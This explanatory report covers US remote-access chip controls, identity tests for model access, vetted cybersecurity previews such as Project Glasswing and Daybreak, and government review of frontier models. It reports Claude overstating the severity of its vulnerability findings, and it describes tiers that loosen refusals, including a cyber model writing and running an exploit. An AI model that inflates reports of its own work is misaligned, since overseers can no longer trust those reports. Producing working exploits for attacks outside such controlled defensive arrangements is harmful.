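The same interim rule, which the Bureau filed on 16 November 2026, deals with a gap in the chip controls. The United States already required a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in data centres in third countries. The Bureau had said in earlier guidance that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as a significant exception to that guidance.

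The new licence requirement concerns companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will rent these companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of a chip's computing power, added up over all the chips. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). WilmerHale calls the limit notably low and says the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

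For example, a supplier renting 800 H100s in Malaysia, or about 12.8 million units, to a Dublin company would need a licence if the company's ultimate parent were Chinese. If the company were Irish-owned, this part of the rule would not apply, even if most of its engineers were Chinese citizens. Splitting the order between two sites would not avoid the licence if the sites shared work over a network, because the Bureau counts linked data centres together. The Chinese-owned company could avoid the licence if it used the chips only to recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users, and if the exporter reported the arrangement. The Bureau does not consider this use the same threat to national security.

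The obligation continues after delivery. If a data centre later starts to serve Chinese companies above the limit, its operator must get a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The Bureau also presumes that an exporter knows of a violation if the data centre won't provide enough information about its customers. Data centres therefore have a stronger reason to ask about ownership than Anthropic's business customers do.

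The rule also requires a licence for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their purpose, because the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Recipients with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Two data centres in Johor can therefore face different rules depending on where their parent companies are based.

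The rule covers chips, but it could also affect access to models. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule reaches businesses that train or provide models for Chinese companies. An AI company that runs its model in an overseas data centre could need to know how much of its capacity there serves Chinese-owned customers. A small firm that sends a few thousand requests a day would use far too little computing to matter under the rule.

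The Bureau calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones. In practice, a ban on buying chips achieves little if the same company can rent them abroad. The legal case is less certain. WilmerHale questions whether the export control statute covers a service that a foreign data centre provides, and the Bureau itself had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it clear authority over cloud access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. Congress may yet settle the question. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to attach chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, including language that would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and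 remote access to them.

### One employee, four answers

The Toronto firm's American employee shows why it matters which test a rule uses. She is in Shanghai for the week, lives in Canada and has a US passport, and a Singapore fund owns most of her employer. The table applies two rules to her, one that admits everyone except those from China and one that admits only those from the United States.

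| Test | Her country | Rule that excludes China | Rule that admits only the US | Evidence the provider needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | China | Refused | Refused | Where she is at each session |
| Residence | Canada | Admitted | Refused | Proof of her home address |
| Nationality | United States | Admitted | Admitted | Proof of her citizenship |
| Employer's ownership | Singapore | Admitted | Refused | Records of every owner up to the ultimate parent |

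When she returns to Toronto next week, she will pass all four tests under the first rule. If a Chinese company then bought the fund, she would fail the ownership test without moving or changing jobs.

Rules based on nationality can also depend on residence and immigration status. Under US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as exporting it to their home country, even if the technology never leaves the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For this purpose, the Export Administration Regulations do not count US permanent residents, or most people with refugee status or asylum in the United States, as foreign persons. For anyone else with more than one nationality, the regulations use the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Releasing technology to a French citizen with a US green card would therefore not be a deemed export,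 although a rule limiting access to US citizens would exclude that person.

A provider that holds only billing data can't apply either test. A card number identifies a bank, a billing address a place, and a tax number usually a business, but none of them records citizenship. A provider that used a US billing address as a substitute would admit many of the more than 20 million noncitizens living in the US and exclude Americans living abroad. Identity verification only partly solves this, because OpenAI and Anthropic accept driving licences, which generally don't show nationality.

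Users are even harder to identify on company accounts. The billing record names the firm, but thirty people may use the account. If the firm has built an app on the model, the provider may also be serving thousands of people whose names only the firm has, if anyone does. Anthropic ran into this problem with the nationality order of June 2026.

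## How do vetted previews work, and have they made systems safer?

Identity and jurisdiction rules determine whether a customer may use a model, and vetted previews also determine when. They give selected organisations early access so that they can repair their software before attackers get a similar tool. The fullest examples are Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, both for cybersecurity. The two companies report thousands of flaws in important software, but maintainers have fixed far fewer. The published figures count flaws and fixes rather than attacks, so they are only indirect evidence about safety.

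### The argument for a head start

Vetted previews are based on differential access, which means shaping who gets AI systems with advanced hacking skills so that defenders gain more than attackers. Attack and defence need largely the same skills, so a developer can't simply remove the harmful ability, but it can choose who gets it first.

Withholding the model from everybody has its own risks. Attackers may use open-weight models a little behind the frontier, steal a better one or build their own, and defenders would then face them with nothing comparable. Proponents call this an "offensive overhang". In 2025 they set out three approaches for developers, which a company can also mix:

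| Approach | Suited to | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk abilities | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Little oversight, and attackers benefit too |
| Manage access | Medium-risk abilities | Several tiers of vetted users | Complicated to run, and slow for honest applicants |
| Deny by default | The highest-risk abilities, such as giving a small gang the hacking power of a state | A few closely monitored defenders | Most defenders go without |

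To choose between them, the developer first rates the model's hacking skills from 0 (no ability) to 6 (the level of a well-resourced state). It uses the highest score, so a model with a 2 in one skill and a 5 in another counts as a 5. It then considers how securely each defender could use the model and how much harm an attack on that defender would do.

A company that makes an operating system is a strong candidate for early access because it has a large security team and each repair protects all its users. A small water utility matters a great deal to its town but may have nobody who can run the model, and a thief who stole its login would get the model too. This reasoning favours giving access to big technology companies and expecting everyone else to benefit through better software. Proponents accept that this can widen the gap between rich and poor organisations, and that the chosen defenders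 become more attractive targets.

For any particular flaw, the head start works only if the defenders finish in time:

time to find + time to confirm + time to fix + time to install the fix < time until attackers have a similar tool

A better model greatly shortens the search but helps less with the other steps, which still need people. Even if no outsider gets into the preview early, it is uncertain how long it will take outsiders to get a comparable model. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or from December 2026 onwards. Some people thought GPT-5.5 was already about as good. If they were right, Anthropic's lead over its closest rival lasted only a few weeks.

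### Project Glasswing

At first, Glasswing came close to denying access by default. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source code, and to test their defences with simulated attacks.

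Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens. Partners agreed to share information and good practice with each other "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on the fixes it could disclose. The announcement did not require partners to publish what they found or fixed, which later made the results hard to judge.

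On 2 June, after working with the US government among others, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, which first had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic chose them mainly by how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included companies in power, water and healthcare. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of behind-the-scenes lobbying by others for access to Mythos Preview.

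Anthropic never set an end date for the preview. It intended to release models of this class to the public once it had strong enough safeguards. On 2 June, it said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them. A week later, it launched Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers to block dangerous requests. Either it finished the safeguards very quickly or its standard for "strong enough" was looser than its earlier statement suggested. The invited group's privileged access continued after the public launch. On 6 October, Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move to Specialized Access, the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program, where each organisation may normally have up to 25 users.

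### Daybreak

Daybreak is closer to managed access. Organisations and individuals apply, and OpenAI sorts them into tiers. When Daybreak launched in May, CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* called it a more open but still carefully gated alternative to Mythos. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that about 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval by September. That is roughly ten times the number of members Glasswing had in June, although one organisation can have several workspaces.

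OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what each level of access changes. A user asks for a working exploit for a flaw that the developers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, had already announced. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers to write a scanner that checks for vulnerable versions. For a user with trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but declines to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was then previewing with defenders of critical infrastructure, carries out that request too.

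Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red have since replaced those levels. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models complete requests such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. Blue access made almost no difference on these requests: the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% without it and 2.0% with it. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%.

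The test measures willingness rather than skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the ordinary model on another internal test, which involved finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributes the lower score to the Cyber model's shorter reports. Willingness still matters to defenders, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them had been running into frequent refusals from frontier models.

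Users accept monitoring and limits on what they may test in return for fewer refusals. OpenAI advises them to run the models in environments isolated from production systems and the open internet. OpenAI's guide to the programme does not require users to report how many flaws they fix. Daybreak has no end date, but its previews end when a newer model takes over. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027 and has told customers who still use it to migrate.

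### Astra and Argon

In August OpenAI postponed its model Astra because safety tests had found critical hacking abilities, Axios reported. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the same day as a large package of help for defenders, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. OpenAI now restricts only Astra's cyber abilities. As of 30 November, customers without Daybreak approval use Astra with the standard safeguards. Only users in organisations with Red approval can get fewer refusals, including staff enabled for Blue.

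When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, it restricted the whole model to members of its Fairwind Program. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reported that Google vets each organisation, admits only approved teams, and forbids them to resell or share their access. That phase lasted two weeks. Google then released Argon to paying developers, businesses and subscribers worldwide, but not to users of the free Gemini app, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

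Fairwind continues as a tier that gives vetted defenders a version of Argon with specialised cybersecurity abilities, and Google planned to admit hundreds more participants, according to The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*. A two-week head start is long enough to test a product and perhaps fix a few urgent flaws, but not to repair much of the world's software. Any lasting advantage Fairwind gives defenders therefore comes from the specialised version.

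### What the companies found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the project's first weeks. The partners counted flaws in their own products, and Anthropic added up the results. The report doesn't give the total that partners had fixed.

Some individual results are more informative. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and judged the model's false-alarm rate to be lower than human testers'. The model also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. This is the report's only example of a specific crime prevented, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

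Mozilla's result is the most convincing because the organisation fixed what it found. While testing Mythos Preview, it repaired 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from the previous generation of models, had found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Mythos Preview's total is about twelve times as high, but this wasn't a controlled test, and a longer or wider search may explain some of the increase.

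OpenAI reports that its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Google confirmed and fixed one of them, a high-severity flaw. OpenAI also claims to have found more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of a popular operating system and three critical ones in a popular database. It hasn't named the products, presumably because the flaws are still unfixed, so outsiders can't check these claims. All of these are OpenAI's own discoveries, so they don't show what Daybreak's members achieved with their access.

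### What happened to the open-source flaws

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model first lists suspected flaws. Six outside security firms engaged by Anthropic then try to reproduce the flaws and judge their severity, after which the software's maintainers get a report. Some maintainers prefer the raw findings, which Anthropic sends without the outside check.

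Anthropic keeps a running count on a public dashboard. Alan Coopersmith quoted the May figures on a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures are from Anthropic's latest update (Anthropic, 2026). The shares and the bottom row are calculated from these figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
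| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reports without a patch tripled, even though the share with one doubled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic sent an average of 21 reports a day and learned of about three patches a day. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if no new ones arrived.

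This probably overstates the problem somewhat. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without the outside check, and some of them will be wrong. Maintainers may also decide that a real bug isn't worth fixing, or fix one without Anthropic noticing. On the other hand, there is also a backlog of confirmed findings waiting to be reported. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 of them to maintainers, a delay it blames on limited capacity.

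The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. This high rate suggests the model isn't just producing false alarms. The rate may not hold for all 37,966 suspected flaws, because the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of them, starting with those that looked most serious. Anthropic also counts a finding as valid even if someone else had already reported it.

### Outside checks

The most thorough outside check comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic publishes totals and a ledger of individual findings, whose details it reveals after the maintainers have had time to respond. In June VulnCheck compared the ledger with the totals and found 27 fixed vulnerabilities in the ledger, against Anthropic's claim of 88 published advisories.

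VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity repeated the exercise in September (Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By then Anthropic claimed 421 patches, but its ledger listed 202, so outsiders could trace fewer than half of them. The gap may partly reflect timing, since Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk. Others had already patched eighteen of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

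Garrity also found that Claude exaggerates how serious its findings are. Claude rated 91.5% of the findings that maintainers also rated as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic's own data show a similar pattern. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and they agreed with the severity rating for 62.4% of them. The 10,000 figure for Glasswing's partners may also be inflated if they relied on the model's ratings, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they did.

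The results were poor for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Garrity cites its developer, Daniel Stenberg, who received five findings and confirmed only one as a vulnerability. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Five findings are too few to outweigh the thousands that the outside firms reviewed, but they show how a bad batch creates work for a maintainer, who has to investigate all five.

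In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the May data "fishy" and objected to Anthropic asking for people's trust while withholding the details. There is good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but totals, such as how many flaws each partner has fixed, needn't be. Schneier also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. AISI's tests don't settle that point, because they measured how well the model attacks a network.

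Other figures published by outside groups also come from Anthropic. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, put the patch rate in May at roughly six percent, but it took both figures behind that rate from Anthropic's dashboard. The best independent evidence is probably the patches, since a maintainer has little reason to fix a flaw that doesn't exist.

### Finding is faster than fixing

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: it might have missed some, maintainers were overloaded, and most reports were still within the 90 days that the industry usually allows before somebody publishes a flaw. It expected many more patches soon. By 20 August, every report in the May total was more than 90 days old. Yet even if all 629 patches known in November were for those reports, about 60% of the reports would still have no known patch.

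Anthropic also said that a high- or critical-severity bug takes two weeks to patch on average. That average almost certainly excludes bugs that nobody has patched yet, so it probably understates how long patching takes. At the time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported to them.

Overload seems to be the main reason. Open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers, were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company agrees on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings, so the maintainers' capacity limits how much the head start can achieve.

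Suppose a volunteer project can fix five flaws a month and used to learn of four. A new model raises the number it learns of to 40. After a six-month preview, the project has learned of ten times as many flaws but fixed only a quarter more, 30 instead of 24, and 210 remain unfixed. It can also choose to fix the 30 worst flaws out of 240 instead of whichever 24 turned up. But that depends on knowing which are the worst, and Claude's judgement has been weakest on severity.

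Companies that repair their own code are in a much better position. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws because it had the engineers and didn't need anyone's permission. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for businesses, used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, over three times the open-source total for the whole period to November. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general release. Anthropic doesn't say how serious those flaws were, and Mythos Preview can find subtler ones. Even so, the comparison suggests that for many organisations, access to the best model matters less than having staff to act on its findings.

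The obvious remedy is to send a patch with the report. OpenAI does this in Patch the Planet, which it built with the security firm Trail of Bits. Experts check the model's findings and test a patch before a maintainer sees it. In early October, OpenAI's *Daybreak* web page listed 858 findings in 41 projects and 263 finished patches. Maintainers had accepted 143 of those patches, more than half, but these covered only a sixth of the findings. These are OpenAI's own counts, and its findings are not equivalent to Anthropic's reports, so the figures don't show which programme works better. They do suggest that maintainers will accept ready-made patches. Anthropic includes a suggested patch with its reports when it has one.

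Users also have to install the patch, and Anthropic notes that its patch count doesn't guarantee that they have. Publishing a patch can increase the danger for those who delay, because attackers can use it to find the flaw, and OpenAI's React example shows how easily a model can turn a published flaw into a working exploit. In a joint report quoted by CyberScoop, three security groups (the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP) wrote that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

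Vetted previews give defenders a head start when they own the software and employ people to fix it. The evidence so far is much weaker for volunteer-run software, which companies and governments everywhere depend on.

### Small hospitals, utilities and maintainers

At first, small organisations mostly received patches rather than access. The launch partners were large companies and foundations. Glasswing added healthcare and water companies in June, but a town hospital would have struggled to show that an attack on it could affect 100 million people. It would benefit if the maker of its patient-records software belonged to the programme, found a flaw and issued an update. The hospital would still have to install the update without disrupting the wards.

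Open-source maintainers were somewhat better off. They could apply for Mythos Preview through a separate Anthropic programme, and Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source organisations at the launch. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Anthropic added a $35 million fund of usage credits in August. Since October, individual maintainers have been able to apply for Defense Access, the lowest tier of Anthropic's verification programme. Anthropic considers the same tier suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure.

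OpenAI argued in June that defensive abilities should not be "concentrated in the hands of a few". In September it promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months, starting in the United States, for utilities, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The Next Web notes that the support comes as credits, access and training, not cash. Credits reduce what a water utility pays to scan its systems, but they don't pay for an engineer to repair them. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that applying does not guarantee funding or model access.

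OpenAI has made a firmer offer to public bodies, promising to approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue at half the standard price. It is also running a pilot with MS-ISAC, an organisation that shares threat information among thousands of US public bodies, to train an initial group of state, local and water-system defenders. The training may be more useful than the discount because many of these organisations have hardly any security staff.

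Shared scanning is another way around the staffing problem. A security company with access to the model examines many customers' systems, so the customers don't have to run the model themselves. OpenAI's partners have announced more than 35 products and services of this kind, and Anthropic's search of open-source code is similar. This is probably the most realistic option for a small hospital. But a scan only identifies flaws, and if a flaw is in software the hospital bought, only the supplier can fix it.

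It is unclear how many small organisations this has reached. OpenAI does not break down its 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by size, and the examples it gives are cybersecurity companies, defence organisations and law enforcement. It also said that utilities at a meeting it hosted serve more than half the US population, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that this figure measures attendance. OpenAI wants defenders to use up the $1 billion by about March 2027. The number of flaws small utilities had fixed by then would be far better evidence than the amount they had spent.

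## How does the US government influence who gets new models first?

AI companies designed the vetted previews, but since June 2026 the US government has helped decide who gets into some of them. Its written policy is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. It lets a developer show a powerful new model to the government first and then choose the earliest customers together with officials. The process is formally voluntary, but officials began influencing customer lists before it existed. They later wrote rules for it and kept them private, so much of what outsiders know comes from anonymous sources.

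### Testing came first

The government began testing models before it took an interest in their customers. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI allowed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to examine major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the department also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May.

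That spring, the White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations. It cited national security and questioned whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing customers and the government. The government wants to use these models itself, and a presidential memorandum of 5 June tells national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced ones broadly available to their staff. When computing power is scarce, keeping other customers out leaves more for the government, but there is no evidence that a wish to reserve computing power decided any later case. Anthropic announced a larger expansion on 2 June, after working with the government, so the two sides had presumably settled the matter by then.

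### What the order sets up

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark (a set of tests) for measuring how good a model is at hacking. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

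The order does not explain why the benchmark is secret. One plausible reason is that attackers would learn from a public test which abilities worry the NSA, and developers could tune a model to score just below the threshold. But the agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not know whether a model it is training will be covered, and customers waiting for the model have no way to find out.

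The agencies also had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. A developer can use it to ask whether a model under development is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply during that time. The developer works with the government to select the partners. The stated aims of early access are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order sets no criteria for choosing between two applicants who would both serve those aims, and it doesn't specify who decides if the developer and the government disagree.

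Under the order, the 30 days come before release to partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer wants its first partners to start on 1 March 2027, the government could have the model from 30 January. The partners might then have it to themselves for two weeks or for six months, because the order doesn't limit how long everyone else has to wait.

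The order could also widen access. It directs CISA to make it easier for states, local governments and operators of essential services to get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Its examples of such operators are small utilities, community banks and rural hospitals, which the first company previews mostly left out. But the order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, says it is unclear how the government would fund these services.

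The final clause of Section 3, which contains the benchmark and the framework, states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. The order sets no penalty for a developer that stays out. But the clause applies only to Section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so the government still has other ways to block a model. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic ten days after the order. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that officials keep off a partner list cannot sue under it.

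Trump was due to sign an earlier draft of the order on 21 May but pulled out hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI czar, raised concerns. An analysis by the lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between the versions. The draft gave the government longer access, up to 90 days, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14. The signed order also gives the commerce secretary a role in the consultations, which the draft had assigned directly to the head of NIST. The Next Web calls the 90-day review mandatory, while BGR calls it voluntary. BGR's account is probably better because it compares the two texts in more detail. If so, the industry won a shorter review but did not change the basic design.

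### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI went through something like this process in June, five weeks before the framework was due. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and Office of the National Cyber Director asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to an Axios source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

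The preview began on 26 June. O'Brien reported that the government had by then approved roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

Accounts differ on who chose the customers. OpenAI's launch post, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), states that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it only sent a list. But in a memo quoted by The Information, Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the process as sharing names and getting feedback. Tom's Hardware called the customers "handpicked" by the government.

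The memo is probably the best of this evidence, because Altman was telling employees how the launch would work. Together with OpenAI's description, it suggests that the company proposed customers and that officials could reject them. "Handpicked" therefore seems too strong. It is not public whether officials rejected anyone, or on what grounds. They also made these decisions before the classified benchmark was due, so it is unclear what standard they applied to the model.

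On 21 July, Google said that it too had given the government pre-release access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). This is evidence that Google cooperated on testing, but not that officials chose its customers.

### Gold Eagle

In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a programme in which government and companies find and fix software flaws together. It matches the "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" that the executive order directed the Treasury and other agencies to form by 2 July.

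Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates who scans which software, confirms the flaws they find and helps release patches by priority. This could save volunteer maintainers a good deal of work, because companies scanning the same code may otherwise report the same bug twice. The order does not give the clearinghouse any say over who may use a model.

CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reported a much larger role for the government. One anonymous source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving which companies get new models. CNBC also cited a source saying that future rollouts would need explicit government approval for the partners involved, and described the future of Glasswing and Daybreak as in doubt. A White House official replied that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

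The claim about Gold Eagle comes from very few people. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) repeated it the next day without independent confirmation, so it adds little evidence. CNBC's sources may have described a plan accurately, but later events match it only partly. OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak by September, and officials are unlikely to have considered each one. Anthropic's published rules mention US government review only for the top tier of its cybersecurity programme. If officials do approve customers, they probably focus on the most capable models and the first weeks after launch.

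### An unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, though an official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

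The next day, officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, they did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so participants had to rely largely on memory. Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on these meetings, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited on 4 August. The table compares their account with the order.

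| | Executive Order 14409 | The framework, as Axios reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Who reviews | The NSA director determines which models are covered | Officials from various parts of the administration |
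| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | 30 days, in high-security environments, with limits on employee access and detailed logs |
| Trusted partners | Developer and government select them together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

If the sources are right, the framework's "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons, whereas the order concerns only cyber capabilities. One participant described the definition to Axios as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". That may be enough for Anthropic or OpenAI, whose newest models obviously qualify, but a smaller developer would find it much harder to tell whether its models do.

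Excluding open-weight models is also odd from a security point of view, because testing before release matters most for models that nobody can recall. The administration may have excluded them because it wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones, or because companies such as Nvidia favour them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff took part in the meetings and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. The timing doesn't show that Nvidia influenced the decision.

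Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to public release. This makes the tests more useful, since a late change to a model or its safeguards can alter the results. It also makes delays more expensive, because the company has a finished product waiting.

There are good reasons to keep some details private. For example, a description of how the government stores an unreleased model could help a thief. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems that collect sensitive information about models could become targets. But these security risks don't explain why a company can't read the rules for becoming a partner. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, wrote on X that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

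The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### How does a company become a trusted partner?

In August, Fortune (2026) reported that neither the public nor much of the industry knew who the trusted partners were. The Information found the same confusion in September. According to Axios, companies that month also still didn't know how to approach the government or who would review or have access to their models.

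The hypothetical Toronto security firm would have a reasonable claim to a place because it tests banks and the order is partly meant to protect critical infrastructure. But it would not know whom to ask, what evidence to bring or whether a foreign company could qualify. Its best option would be to apply to Anthropic or OpenAI, whose own criteria are public, and hope that the provider put its name forward.

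This also makes the selection hard for outsiders to judge. A list of large banks and cloud companies could reflect a sensible wish to protect the most people, or which companies have lobbyists in Washington. If the criteria were published, outsiders could at least check whether the chosen companies met them.

The administration does not appear to have announced any change to the partner list since September. The list isn't public, so companies could have joined or left without outsiders noticing.

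### What has changed since September

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). These measures concern how a company manages its models, not which customers get them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the time that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

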